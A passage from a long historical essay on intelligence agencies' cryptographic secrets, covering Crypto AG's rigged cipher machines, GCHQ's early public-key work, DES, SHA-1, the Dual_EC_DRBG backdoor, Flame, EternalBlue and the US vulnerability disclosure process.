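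By 1977, NSA was reading about 57 per cent of the enciphered messages it intercepted, compared with an estimated 29 per cent at most without Crypto AG. By the end of the decade, it could read 96 per cent of the messages it intercepted from electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced. It could read only about 7 per cent of those from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor that refused to cooperate. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar, roughly 40 per cent of the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed in the 1980s came from Crypto AG's machines.

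The same report puts the number of customer countries at about 120, while the historians Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring say over sixty. The two figures may measure different things, since the leaked documents name 62 countries as targets and some customers, including Switzerland and Sweden, received sound machines. The targets included allies. NSA kept removing NATO members such as Italy, Spain and Turkey from the list of countries allowed secure equipment, despite the BND's objections.

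Iran was the most productive target. In 1988 the Americans decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80 to 90 per cent of the country's total. When the United States invaded Panama in 1989, decrypts showed that its ruler, Manuel Noriega, was hiding in the Vatican's embassy. During the Falklands War of 1982, Britain read Argentine messages encrypted on Crypto AG machines. According to Crypto Museum, Britain could do this because the Dutch navy shared its methods after NSA had refused to help.

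In the 1970s, the military dictatorships of South America hunted down their opponents together in a campaign called Operation Condor. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices Without Realizing the CIA Owned the Company* (2020) raises the question of what American officials knew about the killings in Argentina and the murder of the Chilean exile Orlando Letelier in Washington. If they were reading the dictatorships' messages, they may have known a great deal while the killings were going on, but acting on that knowledge could have endangered their access to the messages.

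### Planting a weakness and finding one

Bletchley Park found weaknesses in Enigma that the Germans had created by accident. Someone who finds a weakness only has to keep the codebreakers and the people who read the decrypted messages quiet, but can lose it whenever the target improves its cipher. The CIA and the BND planted weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines, so when a customer asked for something better, they could usually supply a new version whose messages NSA could still read. But they had to control the company's products, engineers and sales staff for as long as they wanted the secret to last. NSA also planted a weakness if, as many cryptographers suspect, it weakened a standard for generating random numbers.

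The engineers were the hardest to control. Almost none of them knew who owned the company, and they wanted to build good machines. Managers kept telling them to replace their own designs with plainly weaker ones from outside. In February 1979 one engineer, Jürg Spörndli, discovered that someone who knew 100 characters of a message could break the company's best-selling machines. NSA had expected the design to last twenty years. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed a cipher that NSA could not read, and the factory made fifty machines with it before NSA could substitute its own version. The owners allowed those fifty to be sold because the buyers were banks.

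The head of development, Peter Frutiger, caused the most trouble. When the Syrian army found that its speech encryptor was weak, he gave it a strong cipher, and NSA lost the Syrian traffic. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired him in March 1977. NSA had opposed this, because it thought an angry former employee would be more dangerous than a difficult one. (Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the operation all along and had left for reasons of conscience.)

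That same year the former head of development correctly told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and ordered it to weaken its machines. The police asked the army's signals office for help, and it recommended getting hold of a suspect machine abroad, which took until 1982. The office's experts found that the circuits did not match the manual, but even though they had been told what to look for, they could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

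Around 1980 the owners hired Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor who knew the secret. He spent fifteen years as the company's scientific adviser, redesigning his colleagues' ciphers so that the NSA could break them, persuading those colleagues that the changes were necessary, and reassuring customers.

### Customers who complained and stayed

By 1976 Italy and Egypt had found that the company's first electronic machine was weak. Crypto AG fitted a better cipher, which NSA could still break with more computing. In November 1978 the Yugoslavs showed two visiting employees how they had broken another model. NSA rushed a fix to Frankfurt, but then learned that engineers who did not know the machines were rigged had already supplied their own fix.

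The Argentine navy found the weakness in Spörndli's machines in June 1979, four months after he did, and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. Wagner offered NSA's repair, and the navy accepted it. But the Argentines, who had been a target for years, also wanted to be able to read their neighbours' messages, so they asked Crypto AG not to tell those neighbours about the flaw.

After the Falklands War, Argentina learned that the Americans and British had broken its systems. Widman flew to Argentina and blamed an old speech scrambler, which really was insecure, and said that nobody had broken the digital machines. The Argentines believed him and kept buying from Crypto AG.

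Customers who found flaws had some reason to accept an apology and a repair, since an honest company could have made the same mistakes and responded the same way. The flaw itself did not show whether somebody had put it there on purpose. Dissatisfied customers also had few alternatives, because Western intelligence had influence over most of the other manufacturers. When Chile threatened to switch to Datotek, an American firm, Widman replied that Datotek would never get an export licence, knowing that NSA would block it. Egypt eventually left for an Austrian supplier that the BND controlled. Gretag's machines were secure, so Crypto AG's owners undercut its prices and spread damaging stories about it. Iraq found a more reliable way out when Saddam Hussein insisted that the country make its own equipment.

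### Berlin, Tehran and Baltimore

On 5 April 1986 a bomb exploded in a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers. Nine days later American aircraft attacked Libya. President Reagan justified the raid on television by describing messages that Tripoli and the Libyan mission in East Berlin had exchanged before and after the bombing. Like Baldwin in 1927, he gave up part of a secret to make his case in public. The Washington Post reported the next day that the United States had intercepted and decoded Libyan cables.

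Libya, a Crypto AG customer, bought Gretag machines at some point, but Crypto Museum does not say when or whether the speech was the reason. Iran also noticed the speech, and its officials questioned Hans Bühler, Crypto AG's salesman there. But Iran kept its machines, and two years later the Americans read most of its messages. The Iranians could have assumed that Libya had used its equipment carelessly, and replacing the machines in every ministry and embassy because of a speech about another country would have been costly.

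In March 1992, Iran arrested Bühler on a sales trip to Tehran and held him for nine months on charges that included spying and bribery. The Iranians never mentioned rigged equipment, and the CIA concluded that they had probably seized him to bargain for an Iranian whom Switzerland had arrested. The BND paid all of his $1 million bail because the White House would not let the CIA pay half.

Bühler came home traumatised and felt that the company had done too little for him. Crypto AG fired him in March 1993, again against the owners' wishes. He contacted Frutiger, and a year later he said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND was behind the company. The police questioned him and twenty other people connected with Crypto AG, but only two could describe any tampering, and the rest had only heard rumours. The inquiry closed in May 1995 without finding out who owned the company. The Swiss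 foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993, but had told the police that it had no sign of foreign agencies behind the firm.

On 10 December 1995, the *Baltimore Sun* published the most detailed report. Its reporters had the minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola, the American electronics company helping to develop Crypto AG's new machines. The minutes listed Nora Mackebee, an NSA cryptographer, as a representative of a consulting firm that was a CIA front. Crypto AG called the allegations "pure invention". In a statement quoted in a mailing-list post, *Balto Sun Followup* (1995), it also said that they "just repeat tales which date back 25 or more years". This was a clever reply because a rumour that has gone unproved for that long begins to sound false.

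This time some customers acted. The Washington Post, which later obtained the CIA history, found that at least half a dozen countries, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia, cancelled or suspended their contracts amid the publicity of these years. Iran resumed buying almost immediately.

The accusations then faded, although anyone could look them up. Schneier (2008) retold the story in *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines*, noting that European newspapers had covered it about ten years earlier but that it had received little coverage in the United States. The company stayed in business for another ten years.

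### Germany leaves and the company closes

The Bühler affair frightened the BND more than it did the customers. Crypto AG also no longer made the profits that had once paid for other BND operations, and the Germans disliked American spying on their European partners. The BND and the CIA agreed to separate in December 1993, and the CIA became the sole owner on 30 June 1994 for $17.1 million. The CIA says it kept sharing the intelligence, but a BND officer says the Americans soon altered some of the ciphers so that Germany could no longer read them.

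The operation then became less valuable as strong encryption methods became public standards, governments could get them as software, and more traffic moved to channels that were hard to intercept. In early 2018 a Swedish entrepreneur, Andreas Linde, took over the company's products and its foreign business, and three of its directors bought the part that served Switzerland. Linde may well not have known about the CIA's role.

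The CIA had written a history of the operation with the help of German officials, and the German side received a copy in about 2005. Journalists obtained that copy, and on 11 February 2020 the German broadcaster ZDF, The Washington Post and Swiss television published their findings. The secret had survived many customers and former employees before the owners' own history revealed it.

The Swiss parliamentary committee (the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation) opened an inquiry two days later and reported that November. It found that from 1993 the Swiss foreign intelligence service had collected technical details of the weak machines, later with American consent, so that it too could read other countries' messages. The committee concluded that Switzerland therefore shared responsibility for what the company had done. It found no evidence that the service had told any defence minister before 2019.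 In 2017 the director of the successor service had refused even to accept a memorandum on the subject.

The government had meanwhile suspended the general export licences of the companies that took over Crypto AG's business, a suspension the committee considered unjustified. In July 2020, Linde's company announced it was laying off 83 of its 85 employees.

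## Mathematical discoveries that agencies kept to themselves

Crypto AG's owners could read its customers' messages because they had planted the weaknesses themselves. Codebreaking agencies have also kept mathematical discoveries secret, but outsiders could make the same discoveries through their own research. Where we know when both groups made a discovery, the agencies were about two to sixteen years ahead. They sometimes used what they knew to strengthen ciphers that anyone could inspect, which gave outsiders hints about the discoveries.

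### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages had to share a secret in advance, such as a codebook or a list of settings. Distributing these secrets was difficult for the British armed forces. James Ellis worked on such problems at GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, in the section that protects the government's own communications. Ellis writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone thought secure communication obviously needed a shared secret, so nobody looked for a way to do without one.

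Ellis changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report, which described how the person receiving a telephone call could add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, even though the caller knew no secret. Ellis saw that this worked because the recipient took part in the encryption. One night in bed, he wondered whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and within a few minutes he proved that it could in principle.

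In his report of January 1970, Ellis imagined three enormous tables that anyone could see. The recipient picks a secret number, looks it up in the first table and gives the result to the sender. The sender uses that result and the second table to disguise the message. The recipient then looks up the disguised message and the secret number together in the third table to find the original. An eavesdropper has all the tables but not the secret number. The tables would be impossibly large, so Ellis had shown that such a system could exist, but not how to build one.

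Clifford Cocks found a practical method, which he set out in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* on 20 November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and sends out only their product, *N*. The sender raises the message *M* to the power *N*, divides by *N* and sends the remainder:

*C* = *M*ᴺ mod *N*

If *P* is 3 and *Q* is 5, then *N* is 15, and the message 7 becomes 13, the remainder when 7¹⁵ is divided by 15. The recipient, who knows the two primes, cubes 13 and divides the result by 5, which leaves a remainder of 2. Dividing 13 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1. The message must be 7, the only number below 15 that leaves both remainders. An eavesdropper could do the same after splitting 15 into 3 and 5, so real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, whose product is very hard to split.

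A colleague, Malcolm Williamson, described another method in January 1974. He later thought of a simpler one, in which two people openly exchange numbers and each calculate the same secret key, but he did not write it up until August 1976. By then the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had publicly suggested that public-key cryptography was possible, and that November they published the same key exchange. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case. GCHQ had been ahead by about six years with the general idea, three and a half with Cocks's method and perhaps two with the key exchange.

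The agencies seem to have gained little from this lead. Schneier (1998) points out that the first military device to use public-key methods, an American secure telephone, dates from the mid-1980s, long after academics had explained the technology. Academics also published some public-key methods that GCHQ had not found.

GCHQ kept its part in the story secret for another twenty years. It put Ellis's account on the internet in December 1997, less than a month after he died. On 16 December, in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, Blaze (1997) told other cryptographers where to find it. In a newspaper report that circulated on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1997), a GCHQ spokesman attributed the release to a "pan-governmental drive for openness".

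Ellis wrote that agencies normally reveal such work only when secrecy clearly has no further benefit. It is hard to see what benefit remained after 1978, when all the main methods were in print. Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that GCHQ released Ellis's original 1970 papers later still, when its director gave a speech at MIT.

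### Why nobody would explain DES

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages from cash machines. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which the American government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. The National Bureau of Standards ran the selection and relied on the NSA to judge the candidates.

DES scrambles a message 64 bits at a time, in sixteen rounds, using a 56-bit key. In each round, eight tables called S-boxes replace groups of six bits with groups of four. Without these tables, DES would be easy to break. The government published them, but neither IBM nor NSA would fully explain why they contained those particular numbers.

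Some scientists suspected that NSA had hidden a trapdoor in the substitution tables (S-boxes) of the Data Encryption Standard. At a workshop in September 1977, participants complained that IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM replied that NSA's tests had produced sensitive information, which NSA had asked it not to discuss. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that NSA had not tampered with the design. The study behind this conclusion was classified, so outsiders could not check it.

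IBM and NSA were hiding a technique now called differential cryptanalysis. Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, later explained that the team knew about it by 1974 and called it the "T attack". The codebreaker takes two messages that differ in a known way and follows that difference through the rounds of encryption. The key cancels out of the difference between the two inputs to an S-box, much as the pad numbers did when Soviet clerks used the same page twice. Some differences come out of the S-box more often than others, and with enough pairs of messages the codebreaker can use these small biases to work out the key.

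IBM had chosen the S-boxes to keep the biases small. Publishing its criteria would have revealed the attack to any competent reader, and the attack also worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith (1994) says in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM withheld the criteria after discussions with NSA so that the United States would not lose its advantage over other countries.

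Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, began to investigate the technique in 1988. In July 1990, their paper *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* showed that it could break a version of DES reduced to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. Bert den Boer had used some of the same ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a Japanese cipher, and Sean Murphy published an attack on a newer version of FEAL in 1990. Even if Biham and Shamir had worked on something else, the secret probably would not have lasted much longer.

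The full DES resisted the attack well. Even an improved version needed about 140 trillion messages chosen by the codebreaker and encrypted by the target's own machine. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, found that almost any change to DES's structure made it much weaker, which strongly suggested that the designers had known about the attack. Coppersmith confirmed this to them shortly before the book went to press, but would not say whether it was the strongest attack his team had known. His paper followed in 1994, after outsiders had worked out several of the design criteria from the published tables.

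It is still unclear who deserves the credit for the S-boxes. The Senate committee said that IBM had designed the cipher and that NSA had only "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes. Dickie George, an NSA official who had helped evaluate DES, told a conference in 2011 that his agency "had to change the S-boxes" to make them strong enough (Route Fifty, *NSA reveals its secret*, 2011). He added that the surviving notes from different teams did not all agree. Perhaps NSA asked for stronger S-boxes and IBM produced them.

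Critics of the Data Encryption Standard were right that its key was too short. According to Wikipedia's *Data Encryption Standard*, NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and IBM and NSA settled on 56. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a machine costing $20 million could try every possible key in about a day. The cr.yp.to blog's *Surreptitious surveillance* (2025), a satire hostile to NSA, quotes a passage from an internal NSA history about whether a public standard could be strong against everyone except an attacker with very sophisticated and expensive techniques. The unexplained S-boxes were sound, and the main weakness was the key length, which was public. Outsiders had correctly noticed that the designers were hiding something, but many wrongly guessed that it was a trapdoor.

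NSA had seen that outsiders might repeat its discoveries. In January 1979 Bobby Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director and warned of serious dangers if Americans published freely on cryptography. Universities and the agency then agreed that researchers could voluntarily submit papers to a review board before publication. The board asked for very few changes, according to NSA's internal history. It could hardly have stopped Biham and Shamir from publishing differential cryptanalysis, because they were working in Israel.

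Foreign designers who did not know about differential cryptanalysis produced weak ciphers in the 1980s. An agency that knew about it could have exploited those ciphers, but nothing public shows whether one did. Agencies may also have made discoveries that outsiders have not yet repeated. Schneier (2025), in *The NSA's "Fifty Years of Mathematical Cryptanalysis (1937–1987)"*, notes that the NSA had released that history a second time, with many passages still blacked out. We can measure a lead only after it has ended, so the longest leads may be missing from the record.

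### One extra line in the Secure Hash Algorithm

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A digital signature normally covers only the fingerprint, so someone who can make two files with the same fingerprint, known as a collision, can move a signature from one file to the other. NSA designed the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), and the government adopted it as a standard in May 1993.

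A year later NIST, the new name of the Bureau of Standards, announced that government mathematicians had found a "minor flaw" in SHA. NIST admitted in *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994) that the flaw made SHA "less secure than had been thought". NSA gave no reason for its proposed change, which moved some bits by one place at one step of the calculation. The corrected standard, now called SHA-1, came out in April 1995.

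The Cypherpunks mailing list's *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA* (1994) observed that the correction needed only one more line of code, and that the need for it offered "some insights" into the agency. Anyone could now compare the two versions and look for an attack that worked on only one of them. In 1998 two French cryptographers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack that could find collisions in the original much faster than trial and error but failed against the corrected version, SHA-1. In 2004 researchers produced an actual collision in the original, while NIST could still report that nobody had found one in SHA-1.

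In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) think the NSA had probably discovered the attack first and changed the standard for that reason. If so, it was about four years ahead. But the NSA had published the flawed version, so its lead over outsiders in 1993 cannot have been very large. When it noticed the mistake, it had to choose between leaving American users with a weak standard and showing foreign cryptographers where to look. It fixed the standard, and outsiders still took four years to find the reason.

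### The warning about Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys. Someone who can predict those numbers can read the messages without breaking the cipher. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers. One of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

The method uses elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used family of public-key methods that protects web traffic, messaging and digital signatures. It depends on two points on a curve, *P* and *Q*, and the standard did not explain where they came from. Anyone who had started with *P* and a secret number *k* and calculated *Q* = *kP* could predict the generator's output. To anyone who did not know *k*, the generator would look as secure as one without this weakness. The designers had understood this from the beginning. A patent application from Certicom, a company that specialised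 in elliptic curves, proposed that a court could hold *k* and release it to the government with a search warrant.

In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out at a conference that the NSA might know *k*. They were right to worry, but NIST left the method in its standard for years.

The warning had little effect partly because it showed only that NSA could have planted a back door. Crypto AG's customers had faced the same difficulty when they found flaws in their machines. The standard also let users generate their own points, which seemed to let them avoid any back door, but products had to use the points NSA had supplied to get official certification.

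The generator was about a thousand times slower than the alternatives, so most experts also assumed that hardly anyone used it and that the warning about it didn't matter. In December 2013 Reuters reported that NSA had secretly paid the security company RSA ten million dollars to make it the default in a popular software toolkit. RSA never denied receiving the money, though it said it would never take a bribe to weaken its customers' protection. Programmers who used the toolkit got the generator without choosing it, and many of the people at risk had probably never heard of the warning.

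On 5 September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had put a back door in the standard, citing documents leaked by the former agency contractor Edward Snowden. The cr.yp.to blog quotes the NSA describing the method's standardisation as an "exercise in finesse". The documents added no new mathematics to what Shumow and Ferguson had said, but they supplied evidence of intent, which was enough for NIST to act. That month it told people to stop using the generator, and it dropped the method from a draft of the standard in 2014 and from the final version in 2015.

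Koblitz and Menezes believe that without Snowden nobody outside NSA would ever have known that the agency had *k*. That seems likely, because mathematicians can't rediscover a well-hidden number by thinking, as they can an idea. Others could still exploit the design. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, found that intruders had altered its firewall software, and researchers showed that the intruders had replaced *Q* with a different point.

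### Flame's forged certificate

In May 2012, security researchers in Russia, Hungary and Iran announced that they had found Flame, spyware that had infected computers in the Middle East, especially in Iran. It could spread through a network by posing as a Windows update. Windows accepts an update only if it has a certificate showing that it comes from Microsoft, and Flame had a forged one.

The forgers exploited MD5, a hash function older than SHA. Researchers published MD5 collisions in 2004, and in December 2008 a team publicly used one to forge a certificate that web browsers would trust. Microsoft had nevertheless left MD5 in one of its licensing services.

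Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer who had worked on the 2008 forgery, examined the certificate from Flame. A collision attack leaves traces in the two files it produces, and Stevens could recognise them from just one. The traces in the certificate did not match any published attack, so somebody had developed a new variant and kept it secret.

An agency can read a message without leaving any trace with the sender, but a forged signature has to reach the target, which may keep it and show it to an expert. In the case of Flame, one small file was enough to show that an unpublished attack existed, although it did not identify the attacker. That June, *The Washington Post* reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame, which neither government confirmed.

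The certificate is weaker evidence that Flame's makers were far ahead, because outsiders had known for years how to forge certificates with MD5, and their published methods might have worked too. The new variant of the attack shows that skilled mathematicians had worked on Flame, but they had not done anything that outsiders thought impossible.

### NSA's change of advice in 2015

NSA had promoted elliptic curves for twenty years. When supporters of RSA questioned the curves' security at a standards meeting in December 1995, NSA's representative left to make a phone call. He returned and announced that NSA considered them secure enough for all US government agencies, including the Federal Reserve. In 2003 NSA paid $25 million to license elliptic-curve patents. Suite B, its 2005 list of recommended methods, included no other kind of public-key cryptography.

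In August 2015 the NSA abruptly replaced that list. Its *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite* advised organisations that had not yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much money on doing so, and to prepare instead for post-quantum cryptography, newer public-key methods that rest on different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers. The agency said elliptic curves were "not the long term solution many once hoped". It did not tell anyone to stop using them, but it dropped P-256, the smaller of its two recommended curves, and kept only P-384. Cryptography Engineering's *A riddle wrapped in a curve* (2015) called the change "one of the great mysteries of the year 2015".

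One theory was that NSA had learned to break elliptic curves. Koblitz and Menezes doubt it. The Snowden documents contained no sign that the agency was ahead of outsiders on the underlying problem, which academics had studied for thirty years without finding an efficient general attack. NSA would also have been reckless to recommend elliptic curves for American secrets if it knew of a weakness that Russian or Chinese mathematicians might also find. Dual_EC_DRBG was different, they argue, because only NSA had the secret number needed to exploit it. The cr.yp.to blog mocks them for trusting the agency's defensive branch as if it were independent, and points out that a member of that branch contributed to Dual_EC_DRBG. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't answer their point about foreign mathematicians.

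Other people suspected the particular curves, which NSA had generated in about 1997. NSA derived each one from a starting number using SHA-1, to show that it had not picked them for a hidden property. But it could still have tried many starting numbers until it got a weak curve. Koblitz and Menezes calculated that if NSA could break one in 2⁴⁰ of the otherwise suitable curves, it would have needed about 2⁴⁸ attempts. There would then be roughly 2²⁰⁹ weak curves of that size, and outsiders would have had to miss them all since 1997. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange replied that NSA could have managed with far fewer weak curves. Koblitz and Menezes accepted that they had overstated the difficulty, but thought NSA almost certainly could not have done the necessary computation in 1997.

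A smaller advance would fit the new list better. The best known general attack on a curve with *n* points takes about *n*^(1/2) steps, or 2¹²⁸ for P-256. If NSA knew an attack that took *n*^(1/3) steps, breaking P-256 would take about 2⁸⁵ steps, and breaking the larger P-384 would take 2¹²⁸. Koblitz and Menezes consider this conceivable and mention the SHA correction as a precedent. But NSA would also have chosen P-384 if it simply wanted a bigger safety margin.

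NSA might instead have known that a large quantum computer was close. The leaked budget counts against this, since NSA's quantum research was only one part of a programme costing $79.7 million. Another theory was that NSA could break RSA and wanted people to keep using it. The new list oddly allowed RSA keys that were no stronger than P-256 against known attacks, but Koblitz and Menezes found no other evidence for this theory. They also discuss whether NSA hoped to goad Russia and China into wasting money on quantum computers.

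They give more weight to politics. After the Dual_EC_DRBG scandal, people would have distrusted anything NSA said about elliptic curves, so the agency may have wanted a fresh start. They also note that NSA had not consulted NIST or warned its major contractors, and that even researchers in its own defensive branch were surprised, which suggests to them that the main reasons may not have been technical.

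NSA gave its own explanation in the *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite and Quantum Computing FAQ*, published in January 2016 (date from Corella, 2016, *NSA's FAQs Demystify the Demise of Suite B*). According to the FAQ, an existing rule would have required new commercial equipment for national security systems to use elliptic curves from October 2015. Such equipment often stays in service for thirty years or more. Its owners would have had to pay for elliptic curves and then again for post-quantum methods, so the agency let them skip the first upgrade. NSA said it had dropped P-256 because newer devices could handle the larger curve and having two levels caused compatibility problems. It did not know if or when a large enough quantum computer would exist, it said.

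An NSA official had already given the budget argument to a company that questioned the announcement. Koblitz and Menezes objected that the argument made no sense for private companies. Their objection is reasonable, but the official explanation accounts for the timing better than the alternatives do, because the deadline was only two months away. NSA could also have had political reasons for announcing the change as it did.

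The SHA correction gave outsiders two formulas to compare, and after four years they found an attack that explained the difference. The 2015 advice changed which methods NSA recommended but not the methods themselves, so outsiders had much less to test. They could only argue about the agency's motives, and some resumed that argument after AI models found new cryptographic weaknesses in 2026.

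## Software flaws held in secret, from EternalBlue to AI bug-finding

The known code breaks can't give a useful average because they are too few and too varied, and they leave out the ones that never came out. Secret software flaws are easier to count because a large program contains many mistakes, many people look for them, and developers keep dated records of who reported what. In 2017 two groups of researchers used such evidence to estimate how long a secret flaw lasts and how often somebody else finds it.

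A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has had no days to fix. An exploit is a tool that takes advantage of a flaw. The holder of a zero-day can get into other people's computers until the maker issues a fix, much as a codebreaker can read messages until the target changes its code. But an exploit, like Flame's forged certificate, has to reach the target's computer, where somebody may capture it. A fix also protects only those who install it, and anyone who studies the fix can see where the flaw was.

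### EternalBlue changes hands

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for Microsoft Windows. In May 2017 The Washington Post reported, from interviews with former officials, that the agency had used it for more than five years and collected a great deal of intelligence. Early versions sometimes crashed the computers they attacked, which risked drawing attention. NSA officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but kept it secret.

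In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had stolen NSA tools, and published some of them. In January 2017 it advertised a set of tools for attacking Windows. NSA, which knew what the thieves might have, warned Microsoft. Microsoft postponed its whole February batch of security updates, citing a last-minute problem, and fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited on 14 March. Microsoft normally thanks whoever reports a flaw, but this time it named nobody. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

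On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked their files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The NotPetya attack in June also used EternalBlue. Both governments blamed that attack on Russia's military, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion.

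The NSA's warning gave Windows users two months to protect themselves from WannaCry, and those who installed the March update were safe from EternalBlue. If the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, far fewer computers would still have had it in 2017, but the NSA would have given up five years of intelligence.

Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. They may not have been the first outsiders to have some of the tools. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of other NSA tools since March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after watching the NSA use them in an attack.

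### How often others find the same flaw

In March 2017, the same month Microsoft released its fix, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of more than 200 exploits from a private collection. Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, estimated that an average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* reports that a quarter of the flaws lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Almost 40 per cent were still publicly unknown. None of the characteristics that Ablon and Bogart examined predicted which flaws would last, so a holder could not tell whether a new find would stay secret for one year or ten.

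Outsiders rarely rediscovered the flaws in the collection, finding and disclosing about 5.7 per cent of them in a typical year. Other flaws disappeared when programmers rewrote the code for unrelated reasons and unknowingly removed the mistake. The German navy similarly disrupted Bletchley Park's codebreaking when it added a fourth wheel to Enigma without knowing that its messages were being read.

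Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a much higher rate in *Taking Stock*. They searched developers' records for flaws that more than one person had reported. In the revised version of the paper, these made up 12.7 per cent of the flaws overall, 10.8 per cent of those in Google's Chrome browser and 21.9 per cent of those in its Android phone software. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1 to 9 per cent.

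Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. RAND's figure is the share of a private collection that outsiders made public in one year. RAND could not detect cases where somebody else found the same flaw and also kept it secret. Ablon acknowledged this weakness in a conference talk, saying that it would be better to compare several private collections and that her results applied only to similar data. The figure from Herr and colleagues is a share of all reported flaws, not a yearly rate.

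The software also differed. Google pays rewards for flaws in Chrome and Android, so many people search the same code with similar tools and tend to find the same mistakes at about the same time. In both products, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. People who build exploits for long use have good reason to search where fewer others do. A secret agency's collection probably resembles RAND's sample more than Google's, but RAND's figure is likely to be too low even for such a collection, because it misses rediscoveries by others who keep their finds secret.

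Neither study counts theft as rediscovery. NSA itself reported the EternalBlue flaw after its tools were stolen, so a researcher using RAND's method would have recorded no rediscovery, even though NSA had lost control of the flaw. Both studies also describe a time when people searched for flaws with automatic tools much simpler than the AI models of 2026.

### Deciding whether to tell the maker

American agencies decide whether to report a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP. "Equities" means the competing interests of different parts of the government. The Obama administration set up the process and kept most of it secret. The Trump administration published its charter on 15 November 2017, after demands for openness that, according to Dark Reading (2017), had grown since the Shadow Brokers' leak.

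The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* makes protecting the public and important infrastructure its main priority. Reviewers consider how widely people use the affected product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, whether the maker could fix it, and whether users would install the fix. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations, and consider whether the agencies could get the same information another way. They also consider how companies and foreign governments would react if they learned that the US government had known about the flaw.

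The review board includes the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security. If it votes to disclose a flaw, the government should tell the maker within seven business days "when possible", according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). The charter also requires a yearly public report.

A common criticism of the process is that NSA provides its secretariat, even though NSA has more to lose from disclosure than almost any other agency. The charter also lets agencies hold back flaws that they obtained under confidentiality agreements with suppliers or foreign partners. Outsiders get too little information to judge the results. NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first or how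 valuable the rest were. Figures for 2023, which became public only in 2025, show that the government disclosed 39 flaws, including ten it had decided to keep in earlier years, but not how many it still had.

Officials reply that they do disclose flaws they would rather keep secret. One told FCW, in *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), that the government had given up "some really exquisite capabilities". Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* quotes an opposing criticism from Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who had worked for NSA and GCHQ. They argued that such a disclosure process is "ill-equipped" to settle the technical and operational questions involved. Reporting a flaw also helps a government's adversaries protect themselves, while they keep their own flaws secret.

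The dispute over disclosure is largely about how often others rediscover the same flaws. Lawfare points out that if rediscovery is rare and flaws last for years, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose. RAND's figures support keeping flaws secret. In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, suggesting that up to a third of the zero-days detected in attacks each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the American government was keeping. But this depended on an estimate of how many flaws the NSA held, which outsiders could not check. EternalBlue is a better argument for disclosure than either rediscovery rate, because it shows how much damage one stolen flaw can do.

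### Claude Mythos Preview

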